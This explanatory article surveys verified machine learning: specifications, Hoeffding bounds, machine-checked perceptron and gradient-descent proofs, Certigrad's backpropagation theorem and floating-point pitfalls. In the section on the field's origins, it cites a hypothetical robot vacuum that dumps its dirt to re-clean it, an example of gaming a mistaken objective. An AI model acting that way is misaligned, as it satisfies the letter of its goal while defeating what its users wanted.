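# Provably correct learning algorithms: what verified learning would require and how far it has progressed

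## What it means to prove a learning algorithm correct

A learning algorithm is a procedure that builds a program from data. For example, given ten thousand emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", it returns a filter that labels new emails. The procedure is called the learner, and the filter is called the model. A learner is provably correct when a proof shows that it meets a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. Researchers have such proofs for a number of small learners and for some narrow properties of large ones.

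Most models today are functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means choosing those numbers. For example, suppose a model predicts y as w times x, so that w is its only parameter, and the training data is a single example with x = 2 and y = 6. The loss measures how badly the model does on data, and here it is the squared error (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the model predicts 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Here its only entry is 8(w − 3), which equals −16 at w = 1, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a large set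 of examples, but estimates each gradient from a small random batch because using all the data for every step would take too much computation. SGD and its variants train nearly all neural networks, the large layered functions behind image recognisers and chatbots.

### Why a sorting program is easier

Proving ordinary software correct is an established practice, and sorting is the usual first exercise. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) specifies that the output must be in order and must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Both requirements are needed, because a program that always returns an empty list meets the first, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Together they allow only one output for any given input.

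A proof of those two clauses covers every possible input, which testing cannot do, and trying to find one can be useful even when the attempt fails. De Gouw and de Boer tried to prove that TimSort, the default sorting program in Java, Android and Python, was correct, and failed because it had a bug. They and other colleagues worked out when the program crashes, repaired it, and verified by machine that the repaired version is free of the bug (de Gouw, Rot and colleagues, 2015, *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*).

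Nobody can write the two clauses for a spam filter. Anyone who could define spam in logic would program that definition directly. A learner is given labelled examples instead, and they cover only a tiny fraction of possible emails. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry raised the same difficulty with self-driving cars in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One module of the car has to tell humans from other objects, and it is unclear what a specification for that module would look like.

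The other difficulty is that learning involves chance. The training data are a random sample and SGD picks its batches at random, so two runs of the same program usually return different models. An unlucky sample can also make any learner return a bad model. A specification can therefore require only that bad outputs be rare, not that the learner return a particular output.

Randomness also makes testing less effective. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, point out that a bug or a statistical irregularity may appear only after many runs. Even then, the symptom may be misleading. A wrong gradient can stall training, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, observed that developers tend to blame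 those other causes, so a real bug can remain indefinitely.

### Five claims

The phrase "this learner is correct" can stand for at least five claims.

1. The program computes the intended quantities, such as the gradient.
2. The procedure converges, meaning that its parameters or its loss approach a limit.
3. The model generalises: it does well on new data from the same source as the training data.
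4. The result has a required property, such as robustness (a small change to an input does not change the output) or privacy (the model reveals little about any one person's data).
5. A given run really followed the procedure.

None of these implies the next, and small counterexamples are enough to show it.

A program can compute every gradient perfectly and still fail to converge. If we raise the toy model's step size from 0.05 to 0.5, the gradient at w = 1 is still −16, but w now jumps to 9, then to −15, and each step triples its distance from 3. So a proof about gradients, like the one Selsam and colleagues completed for their system Certigrad or the more recent one in *TorchLean* (2026), does not rule out a training run that diverges.

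A learner can just as easily converge without generalising. For example, a spam filter that stores every training email with its label and marks all other emails "not spam" reaches zero training loss immediately and stays there, but it never catches a new piece of spam. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) defines the training error as the average loss over the training sample, and the test error as the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the two. Many theorems bound only this gap, but a small gap doesn't guarantee a good model. A filter that labels emails by tossing a coin is wrong about half the time on both old and new emails, so its gap is close to zero. A useful guarantee needs both a small gap and a low training error.

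A model that generalises may still lack the property its users need most. Test error is an average over inputs from the data source, but an attacker's inputs don't come from that source. Seshia and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which tiny perturbations, some perhaps invisible to people, made trained classifiers give the wrong label. An accurate model can also fail to protect privacy. One old and often accurate method diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar patient on file and copying that patient's diagnosis, so the resulting model contains every medical record in its training set.

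The fifth claim requires evidence about the training run itself. Suppose a theorem establishes that a certain training procedure protects privacy. A company can publish the theorem, skip the procedure's expensive steps, and release a model that the theorem does not cover. *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore treats the trainer as a possible forger whose records a verifier has to check. A proof about the finished model does not supply this evidence either, because it can establish that a network is robust without establishing which data and which program produced it.

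The later claims do not imply the earlier ones, either. A robustness proof for a finished network holds even if a bug corrupted half the gradients during training.

### One guarantee worked in full

The simplest learner with a guarantee estimates the bias of a coin, which is the unknown probability p that it lands heads. The learner tosses the coin n times and returns the fraction of heads, p̂. The tosses are the data and p̂ is the model. The specification requires p̂ to be within 0.05 of p with probability at least 99%. How many tosses does that take?

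Wassily Hoeffding published the standard tool in 1963. For n independent tosses and any ε > 0, Hoeffding's inequality is

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To prove the bound, let Xᵢ be 1 if toss i gives heads and 0 otherwise, and pick any s > 0. The estimate is too high by at least ε if and only if exp(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least exp(snε). Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level by its average divided by that level. The chance that the estimate is too high by at least ε is therefore at most exp(−snε) times the average of exp(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p)). Because the tosses are independent, that average is a product of n averages, one per toss. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of them by exp(s²/8), which gives a total bound of exp(−snε + ns²/8). Setting s = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low by at least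 ε, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2exp(−2nε²).

Now call the acceptable failure probability δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this is ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,059.7, so 1,060 tosses are enough.

The formula also shows how many more tosses a stricter guarantee requires. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 roughly quadruples the number, to 4,239. Keeping the original tolerance and cutting the failure probability by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0001, less than doubles it, to 1,981. Hoeffding's inequality is a sound bound, meaning one that is never violated but may be looser than the truth. It is somewhat loose here, since the usual normal approximation puts the number of tosses for a fair coin closer to 660 at the original tolerance and failure probability.

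The guarantee has three parts: an assumption about the data (independent tosses of one coin with a fixed bias), an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Guarantees for larger learners have the same three parts, although some proofs reduce the tolerance or the failure probability to zero. The assumption is the part most likely to fail in practice. If a faulty machine tosses the coin once and records that result 1,060 times, the estimate will be 0 or 1 whatever the coin's bias. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply in this case because the recorded results are not independent.

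### Where the goal came from

Proving a learning algorithm correct draws on two fields that had little to do with each other. The idea of a proof about actual code comes from program verification, whose methods had reached compilers, file systems and the central parts of operating systems by the 2010s. The tolerance and the failure probability come from learning theory. In the 1980s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what it means for a class of models to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable. In the version given in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021), a class is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function g(ε, δ) such that, on any data distribution, g(ε, δ) labelled examples suffice for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition assumes that some model in the class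 labels everything correctly. The formula for the number of coin tosses is a simple example of such a g.

Researchers concerned with AI safety then asked for both guarantees together. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed verification among the field's priorities in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015 and which accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They wrote that PAC bounds mostly covered unrealistically simple settings and needed prohibitively large samples even there. They added that researchers also faced the ordinary problem of showing that software implements the intended algorithm.

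They also separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). In their account, a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and a verified system can still do harm if φ is false or ψ is a mistake. Their example of a mistaken ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

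Seshia and colleagues called the goal Verified AI and proposed a partial way around the missing specification, which is to specify the whole system instead. It is straightforward to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object, even if nobody can specify its module for recognising pedestrians. This mostly shifts the difficulty, since someone still has to connect what the module does to what the car does. The research agendas attracted modest funding, including a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, that paid for Certigrad. Researchers still dispute how much of AI safety could ever be achieved through proofs.

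### Theorems on paper and theorems about programs

The older of the two kinds of result is the pen-and-paper theorem about an idealised algorithm, one that works with exact real numbers and perfectly random draws. Tassarotti and colleagues found that the vast majority of proofs in machine learning theory were of this kind. Such a theorem can be true while the program implementing the algorithm is wrong. Suppose a programmer writes the coin learner so that it stores the number of heads in an 8-bit counter, which goes back to zero after 255. A fair coin gives about 530 heads in 1,060 tosses, so the counter wraps round twice and ends at 18, and the program reports a bias of 0.017. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it doesn't cover errors in how the program counts. Paper proofs can also contain errors, and Tassarotti and colleagues found a flawed argument for one elementary result in standard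 textbooks.

The alternative is to write the program, the theorem and the proof in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks proofs mechanically. As Coretto (2026) explains in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, a small program in Lean called the kernel verifies every inference, including steps that a written proof might leave to "the usual argument". Even 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction, although n + 0 = n holds by definition. This level of detail exposes hidden assumptions. Coretto put five classical results of statistics into Lean and counted 32 mathematical conditions that their proofs needed. The textbooks and papers stated 22 of them and assumed nine without stating them. In the remaining case, the standard proof applied a law of large numbers in a situation that the law, as stated, does not cover,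 though a repair was already known.

Checking a proof by machine does not by itself make the theorem apply to a program. Sonoda and colleagues proved Hoeffding's inequality in Lean, and versions exist for Isabelle and Rocq, but all of these theorems are about ideal averages. To cover the coin program, someone would also have to describe the program inside the proof assistant and prove that the number it prints equals p̂. The 8-bit counter would make that second proof impossible, and the programmer would find the bug while attempting it.

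Even then, the proof assumes that its trusted base is correct. This base consists of the axioms, the kernel, the compiler, the hardware and any numerical library that the program calls. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post on kirancodes.me, describes tests of a file-compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. An AI agent ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which no theorem covered. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends.

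The kernel can also have flaws. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the developers fixed a flaw that July that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Such flaws are a reason to run a second, independent checker rather than go back to proofs on paper.

No checker can tell whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean theorem released with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the proof in the accompanying prose. The kernel also does not check how strong a theorem's assumptions are, as Coretto notes. It would accept a theorem about the coin learner that listed "p̂ is within 0.05 of p" among its hypotheses.

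## The perceptron and gradient descent: complete proofs for simple learners

Researchers have written machine-checked proofs about actual programs for two simple learners, the perceptron and gradient descent. The perceptron proof is shorter and needs no calculus or probability.

Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron in 1957 as a model of the brain. It sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of numbers, and the perceptron has a weight for each number and one extra number, the bias. To classify an input, it multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the products and the bias. It predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

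The learner starts with every weight and the bias at zero and goes through the training examples in order. It updates the model only when the model classifies an example incorrectly or the total is exactly zero. The update adds the input to the weights and 1 to the bias if the label is +1, and subtracts them if the label is −1. The learner repeats this until a full pass through the data produces no update.

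### Why the perceptron stops

The perceptron convergence theorem assumes that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights and bias classifies every example correctly. To simplify the proof, we append a 1 to every input, so that the bias becomes one more weight, and then multiply each extended input by its label to get a vector z. A weight vector v now classifies an example correctly if z·v > 0, and an update replaces v with v + z.

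Because the data are separable, there is a vector u of length 1 and a number γ > 0, the margin, such that z·u ≥ γ for every example. The learner does not need u or γ as input. Let R be the length of the longest z.

Each update increases the overlap between v and u by at least γ:

(v + z)·u = v·u + z·u ≥ v·u + γ.

Since v starts at zero, v·u is at least kγ after k updates. The overlap could also grow just because v is getting longer, so the proof needs a limit on the length:

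|v + z|² = |v|² + 2z·v + |z|² ≤ |v|² + R².

The middle term is never positive, because the learner updates only when z·v ≤ 0. After k updates, |v|² is therefore at most kR². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap of v with a vector of length 1 cannot exceed the length of v. So kγ ≤ v·u ≤ |v| ≤ R√k, which gives

k ≤ (R/γ)².

The standard version of this proof is Albert Novikoff's, from 1962. The result is older than the perceptron. According to *The Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, a chapter of an online textbook, Agmon and, independently, Motzkin and Schoenberg found it in 1954 while working on systems of linear inequalities.

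### A run by hand

Suppose the learner trains on two examples, the input 2 with label +1 and the input 1 with label −1. The table shows the weight and bias after each example.

| Pass | After input 2 (+1) | After input 1 (−1) | Updates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 (no update) | 0, −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 1, −1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1, −1 (no update) | 0, −2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2, −1 | 1, −2 | 8 |
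| 6 | 3, −1 | 2, −2 | 10 |
| 7 | 2, −2 (no update) | 1, −3 | 11 |
| 8 | 3, −2 | 2, −3 | 13 |
| 9 | 2, −3 (no update) | 2, −3 (no update) | 13 |

The learner stops after 13 updates with weight 2 and bias −3. The total 2x − 3 is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, and it changes sign at x = 1.5.

The longest z is (2, 1), so R² = 5. The best separating direction is (2, −3) divided by its length √13, which gives γ² = 1/13 and a bound of 5 × 13 = 65 updates. The bound is loose only because the proof overestimates the length of v. Each update here raises the overlap by exactly γ, but the squared length of v ends at 13, while the proof allows it to reach 65.

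The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, but it is very sensitive to the margin. If we move the second input from 1 to 1.9, the bound rises from 65 to 9,605.

If the data are not separable, the theorem doesn't apply and the learner never stops. Adding a third example, the input 3 with label −1, makes the data inseparable, because no single cut-off puts 2 on one side and both 1 and 3 on the other. A programmer can cap the number of passes, but a run that hits the cap has no guarantee. The theorem also covers only the training examples. If the true boundary were at 1.1, the model trained on the original two examples would mislabel every input between 1.1 and 1.5.

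### The proof in Coq

*Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) gave the first machine-checked version of the proof. Both the learner and its proof were written in Coq (now Rocq), using exact fractions for all numbers and no axioms beyond Coq's own logic.

Coq accepts only functions that always finish, and the perceptron sometimes doesn't. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave their function an extra input, a maximum number of passes, which programmers call fuel. The function returns its weights if some pass produces no update, and returns nothing if the fuel runs out first. Their theorem has two parts:

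- If the data are separable, some amount of fuel is enough, and any larger amount produces the same weights.
- Any weights that the function returns classify every training example correctly.

The second part is easy to prove, since the last pass checks every example. The first part follows the argument above, but that argument counts mistakes, which the program does not record. Murphy and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the program that keeps a list of the misclassified examples, and proved that it stops exactly when the original does.

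This theorem can be used to calculate how much fuel a dataset needs only if a separating line is already known. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave the program unlimited fuel when they translated it into Haskell, an ordinary programming language. They also replaced Coq's fractions and lists with Haskell's own, which are much faster. Coq does not check either change, so both belong to the trusted base.

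They timed the result on two real datasets. One has four measurements of each of 150 irises, and the task is to identify one species. The other has 60 sonar readings for each of 208 objects, which are either rocks or metal cylinders standing in for mines.

| Program | Irises | Rocks and mines |
|---|---|---|
| Verified learner, plain translation | 0.049 s | 95.4 h |
| Verified learner, Haskell fractions and lists | 0.027 s | 2.14 h |
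| Unverified C++, exact fractions | 0.039 s | 6.56 h |
| Unverified C++, floating point | 0.021 s | 48.8 s |
| Verified checker alone | 0.027 s | 0.295 s |

Training took 275,227 passes over the sonar data and four over the iris data. On both datasets, the faster verified learner ran faster than the C++ program that did the same exact arithmetic, so the proof did not slow it down. The exact arithmetic did, though. With floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed number of digits, the C++ program was about 160 times faster than the verified learner on the sonar data. But rounding errors led it to return weights that misclassified two of the 208 objects. On randomly generated problems with 50 examples, it typically misclassified about 60% of the examples, even though every problem was separable.

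### Learn first, then check

The last row of the table describes a different design, in which an unverified C++ program does the learning and a small verified program checks the weights it returns. The checker runs a single pass of the perceptron without the updates. It accepts the weights if they classify every example correctly, and otherwise returns a list of the misclassified examples. Murphy and colleagues proved that whenever the checker accepts, the weights separate the data.

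This guarantee holds even if the C++ program has bugs. The program could even use a different algorithm, since the checker uses only the weights and the data. However, the design does not guarantee that the user gets an answer, because the C++ program might run forever or return bad weights. On the sonar data, learning and checking together took about 49 seconds instead of more than two hours, but the checker rejected the result because of the two misclassified objects. The user would then need to use exact arithmetic or accept an imperfect model.

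This works so well for the perceptron because the specification is easy to check with one pass over the training data. A claim about all future emails can't be checked this way.

### The proof in Isabelle

Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025, revised 2026), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, verified the perceptron as an ordinary program with variables and while-loops, which is closer to what most programmers would write than a Coq function with fuel. They used a framework inside the proof assistant Isabelle and proved total correctness, which means that the program stops and its result meets the specification.

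Proving something about a loop requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. The invariant therefore still holds when the loop ends, however many passes that takes. The two main invariants for the perceptron are the inequalities from the proof above: the overlap v·u is at least γ times the number of updates, and |v|² is at most R² times that number. A third is that if the latest pass made no update, the weights classify every example correctly.

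An invariant does not show that the loop ends, so the proof also needs a variant, a whole number that cannot go below zero and that falls with every pass. Bryant and colleagues used (R/γ)², rounded up, minus the number of updates so far, plus 1 if the latest pass changed anything. In the worked example, the variant starts at 65 + 1 = 66 and is 65 − 13 + 1 = 53 after the eighth pass. The ninth pass makes no update, so the extra 1 disappears and the variant falls to 52. Without the extra 1, the variant would not fall during this final pass, and the proof would fail.

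The invariants involve u, γ and R, which the program cannot access. Bryant and colleagues solved this with ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. They wrote an auxiliary program that takes u, γ and R as additional inputs but never computes with them, proved the invariants for it, and then proved that it is equal to the original program.

Given the program and these annotations, the framework generated 11 proof obligations, statements that together imply the theorem. Automatic provers proved eight directly. The other three needed lemmas about the margin, the growth in length and the number of mistakes, the mathematical steps of Novikoff's proof. The whole development took 208 lines. Bryant and colleagues report that the difficult part was finding suitable invariants and variants.

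### Three theorems about gradient descent

Murphy and colleagues describe the perceptron's update as a step of gradient descent on one example at a time. The loss adds up how far each misclassified example's total is on the wrong side of zero. On separable data this loss reaches zero, so the perceptron can stop when it makes no more mistakes. With most losses, gradient descent only approaches a limit, so the program needs a different stopping rule. Bryant and colleagues' version stops when the length of the gradient is at most a chosen tolerance ε. They proved three theorems about it, each with stronger assumptions and a smaller bound on the number of steps than the last.

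**Smooth losses.** The first theorem assumes that the loss f has a lowest value f* and that its gradient changes at a limited rate: between any two points, the gradients differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The step size is 1/L. Under these assumptions, any two points x and y satisfy

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)|y − x|²,

where ∇f is the gradient. Substituting one step of gradient descent, y = x − ∇f(x)/L, gives f(y) ≤ f(x) − |∇f(x)|²/(2L). As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step therefore lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L). The loss starts at f₀ and cannot fall below f*, so the program stops after at most

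2L(f₀ − f*)/ε²

steps. With L = 10, an initial gap f₀ − f* of 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 400,000 steps.

No method could improve much on this bound without further assumptions. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, proved that for any method there is a smooth loss on which it needs at least a constant multiple of L(f₀ − f*)/ε² steps. This holds even for methods that make random choices or use higher derivatives. The losses in their proof have many parameters, and the number grows as ε shrinks.

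The guarantee is also limited because a point with a small gradient can still have a high loss. For example, the loss 1 + cos w satisfies the assumptions with L = 1, but its gradient is zero at w = 0, where the loss has its highest value, 2. A run that starts there stops immediately and still satisfies the theorem. Guaranteeing a nearly minimal loss would be impractical for smooth losses in general, because the worst-case number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as Carmon and colleagues note.

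**The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.** The second theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption that Boris Polyak used in 1963. For some μ > 0, every point must satisfy

½|∇f(x)|² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*).

In other words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. The loss 1 + cos w violates this at w = 0. Combining the condition with the decrease per step shows that each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − μ/L. The program then stops after at most

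ln(2L(f₀ − f*)/ε²) / ln(1/(1 − μ/L))

steps, rounded up. With μ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls from 400,000 to 123.

**Strongly convex quadratics.** The third theorem covers losses shaped like a bowl, whose curvature in every direction lies between two positive numbers a and A. Fitting a straight line by least squares produces a loss like this, provided that the data determine the line uniquely. Instead of a fixed step size, the program uses exact line search, which chooses the step that lowers the loss the most in the direction of the gradient. Each step multiplies the gap by at most ((A − a)/(A + a))², and the bound becomes

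ln(2A(f₀ − f*)/ε²) / ln((A + a)²/(A − a)²).

With a = 1 and A = 10, that is 33 steps.

The first two theorems require the user to know L, or an upper bound on it, to set the step size. The toy loss (2w − 6)² from the previous section has L = 8, so the step size should be 0.125, which happens to reach the minimum in a single step. A user who wrongly took L to be 2 would choose a step size of 0.5, which made the same example diverge. Usually nobody can calculate L for a large model, and the program does not check it.

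The three theorems took 1,085 lines of Isabelle, although the loop they describe contains only two assignments. Most of the effort went into the mathematics, including facts about integrals needed to prove the first inequality.

Researchers have proved related results in Lean. *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2024) bounds the loss after a given number of steps when the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) includes a proof that the gradients come arbitrarily close to zero for methods that choose a new step size each time. The proof starts from a limit on the sum of the squared gradient lengths in a run. If every gradient were longer than some positive ε, each step would add at least ε² to that sum, which would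 eventually exceed the limit. This argument does not bound how many steps the gradients take to get close to zero.

These gradient descent theorems all assume that each step uses the gradient over all the data, so they do not cover SGD, whose random estimates can point in the wrong direction and raise the loss. The main Isabelle proofs also assume exact arithmetic, though Bryant and colleagues have since added floating-point versions that the AI agent Claude Code wrote. Their program receives a function that computes the gradient, and the theorems assume that this function is correct. For the toy loss, anyone can check the formula 8(w − 3) by hand, but a neural network's gradient comes from complex software that may have bugs.

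## Certigrad: proving that training computes the right gradients

Neural network software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the parameters. For the toy loss (2w − 6)², the program first computes the prediction p = 2w, the error e = p − 6 and the loss e². At w = 1 these are 2, −4 and 16. The program then works backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to e is 2e, or −8. Since e changes as much as p, the derivative with respect to p is also −8. Since p changes twice as fast as w, the derivative with respect to w is −16.

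A network has far more steps, but the program needs only one backward rule for each kind of operation, such as squaring or matrix multiplication. If a value feeds into several later operations, the program adds up their contributions. Programmers call this method automatic differentiation. A mistake in any rule can corrupt the gradient of every network that uses that rule.

Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, a machine learning system in Lean, and gave a machine-checked proof that its version of backpropagation is correct. They describe this as the first use of such proofs in developing a machine learning system.

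### Why a wrong gradient is hard to notice

If a programmer writes the backward rule for squaring as e instead of 2e, the gradient at w = 1 is −8, half of what it should be. With a step size of 0.05, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to w = 3 instead of two-fifths, so the loss still falls to zero. Someone watching the loss would see slightly slow training and might raise the step size. A bug that returned zero gradients for some of a network's parameters could be equally hard to spot, because training would still update the other parameters.

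The usual test is to move one parameter slightly up and down, measure how the loss changes, and compare the result with the computed gradient. This can catch many bugs, but only at the points the programmer tries. It is also harder to use on programs that make random choices, because their gradients are only supposed to be right on average.

Mistakes can also enter before anyone writes code. Programmers often replace an average over random draws with a formula that they have worked out by hand. For example, if x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average log density of x under the standard normal distribution is

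−½(σ² + μ² + log 2π).

Selsam and colleagues give the example of a bug that puts a minus sign in front of μ² in this formula. The wrong formula still gives the right value at μ = 0, but everywhere else its derivative with respect to μ has the wrong sign, so training would push μ in the wrong direction.

Even expert teams can struggle to tell whether they have a bug. Selsam and colleagues cite a report about Theano, a machine learning library that had been under development for almost a decade. One model's loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers ran experiments and compared Theano with other systems before they agreed that the cause was probably a bug. They had not found it when the Certigrad paper came out.

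### The theorem

Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs. Each node is an ordinary calculation or a random draw, and arrows carry its result to later nodes without forming a loop. The final nodes are costs, and the loss is the expected value of their sum, meaning its average over all the random draws.

For example, suppose one node draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the next node computes the cost z². The loss is θ² + 1 and its gradient is 2θ, which is 6 at θ = 3. A program can write z as θ + ε, with ε drawn from the standard normal distribution, and backpropagate to get 2(θ + ε). At θ = 3, the result is 7 if ε is 0.5 and 5 if ε is −0.5. Individual results are usually wrong, but the estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all possible draws is exactly the true gradient, 6.

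Certigrad's main theorem is that backpropagation always gives an unbiased estimate:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)].

Here g is the graph, θ its parameters, X the values at its nodes in one run, and E the average over runs. The left side is the program's average output, and the right side is the gradient of the loss. The theorem has four preconditions.

**The graph is well formed.** Every node has its own identifier and every cost is a single number.

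**The gradients exist.** Certain nodes, determined by the graph's structure, must be differentiable for every possible random draw. Suppose z is uniform between 0 and 1, and the cost is 1 if z is below θ and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is θ, so the true gradient is 1. But for any z other than θ, a small enough change in θ leaves the cost unchanged, so backpropagation returns 0. The derivative fails to exist only when z equals θ, which has probability zero, but that is enough to make the answer wrong.

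**The integrals exist.** Expected values are integrals, and some are infinite. If the cost is θ/z, with the same z, every draw has a finite gradient, 1/z, but the expected cost is infinite for any positive θ.

**The gradient can move inside the integral.** Training needs the gradient of the average cost, but backpropagation averages the gradients of individual draws. These can differ even if both exist. For example, if z is drawn uniformly from (0, 1) and the cost is (θ³/z²)·exp(−θ²/z), the expected cost is θ·exp(−θ²), whose gradient at θ = 0 is 1, but the gradient for every draw is 0 there.

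Most models used in practice satisfy all four conditions for simple reasons, but no algorithm can check them for every possible graph. Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for a proof that a given model satisfies them.

They also proved that certain rewritings of a graph leave its loss unchanged. One replaces a draw from a normal distribution with mean θ by θ + ε, as in the example above. Without this step, a standard unbiased estimate of the gradient is z²(z − θ). At θ = 3, this estimate and 2(θ + ε) both average 6, but the first has a variance of 222 and the second a variance of 4. The main theorem covers only the average, so a program can satisfy it and still produce gradients too noisy to be useful.

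### How a failed proof exposes a wrong program

Selsam and colleagues illustrate their method with softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), which some networks use. Suppose a programmer thinks its derivative is 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove this in Lean. After applying the definitions and the rules of calculus, Lean displays what remains to be proved:

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This is true only at x = 0, so the proof cannot succeed. The right side is the correct derivative, and the programmer can copy it into the program. Testing the program at x = 0 would have missed the bug, since both formulas give ½ there. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.88.

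They wrote much of Certigrad this way. Their first version of backpropagation returned zero, and they used the steps they could not prove to work out what the code should do. They added two of the four preconditions after the proof failed for graphs that the original specification allowed.

The first version was correct but slow, because it handled one parameter at a time and repeated many calculations. Selsam and colleagues then wrote a faster version that handled several parameters together and stored intermediate results for reuse. They tried to prove that it always gave the same answer as the slow one. The new code was short and simple, but it contained two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic. They found both while attempting the proof, which also made it clear how to fix them.

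### The experiment and the trusted base

To test whether Certigrad was practical, Selsam and colleagues used it to train a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. This kind of network compresses an image into a short list of random numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. Theirs had two layers for each step. They trained the same model in Google's TensorFlow library, with both systems running on two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data.

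As with the perceptron, the proof does not slow the program down, but much of Certigrad's speed comes from code that the proof does not cover. Besides Lean itself, Certigrad's trusted base has four main parts.

Selsam and colleagues assumed standard facts about the real numbers and the integral as axioms, rather than constructing both from first principles. A single false axiom would make every theorem worthless. For example, assuming x/x = 1 without requiring that x is not zero leads to 0 = 0·1 = 0·(0/0) = (0·0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their early axioms left out conditions about integrals, and they corrected them after finishing the main proof. The correction added the last two preconditions to the theorem but required no change to the program.

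Certigrad's proof is about matrix operations defined in Lean, but the program uses the C++ library Eigen to perform them. A bug in Eigen could therefore make the gradients wrong.

**The random number generator.** The theorem assumes truly random draws, but the program uses a pseudorandom generator, which computes numbers that only look random. If the generator's values for ε averaged 0.1 instead of 0, the gradient in the example above would average 6.2 instead of 6.

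The theorem is about real numbers. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that replacing them with floating-point numbers, which are rounded, technically invalidates the specification. They treat rounding as a separate, well-understood kind of error that further proofs could rule out.

### Why rounding is more than a small error

A 32-bit floating-point number stores about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Computing (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces and may add them in different orders, so two correct programs can return different gradients.

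A formula can also be correct for real numbers but fail on a computer. The derivative of softplus, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), is almost exactly 1 at x = 100. But in 32-bit arithmetic, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to store and becomes infinity, so the program divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", which can spread through the whole network. Writing the derivative as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) avoids the problem. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so a proof about real numbers can't show which one will fail on a computer.

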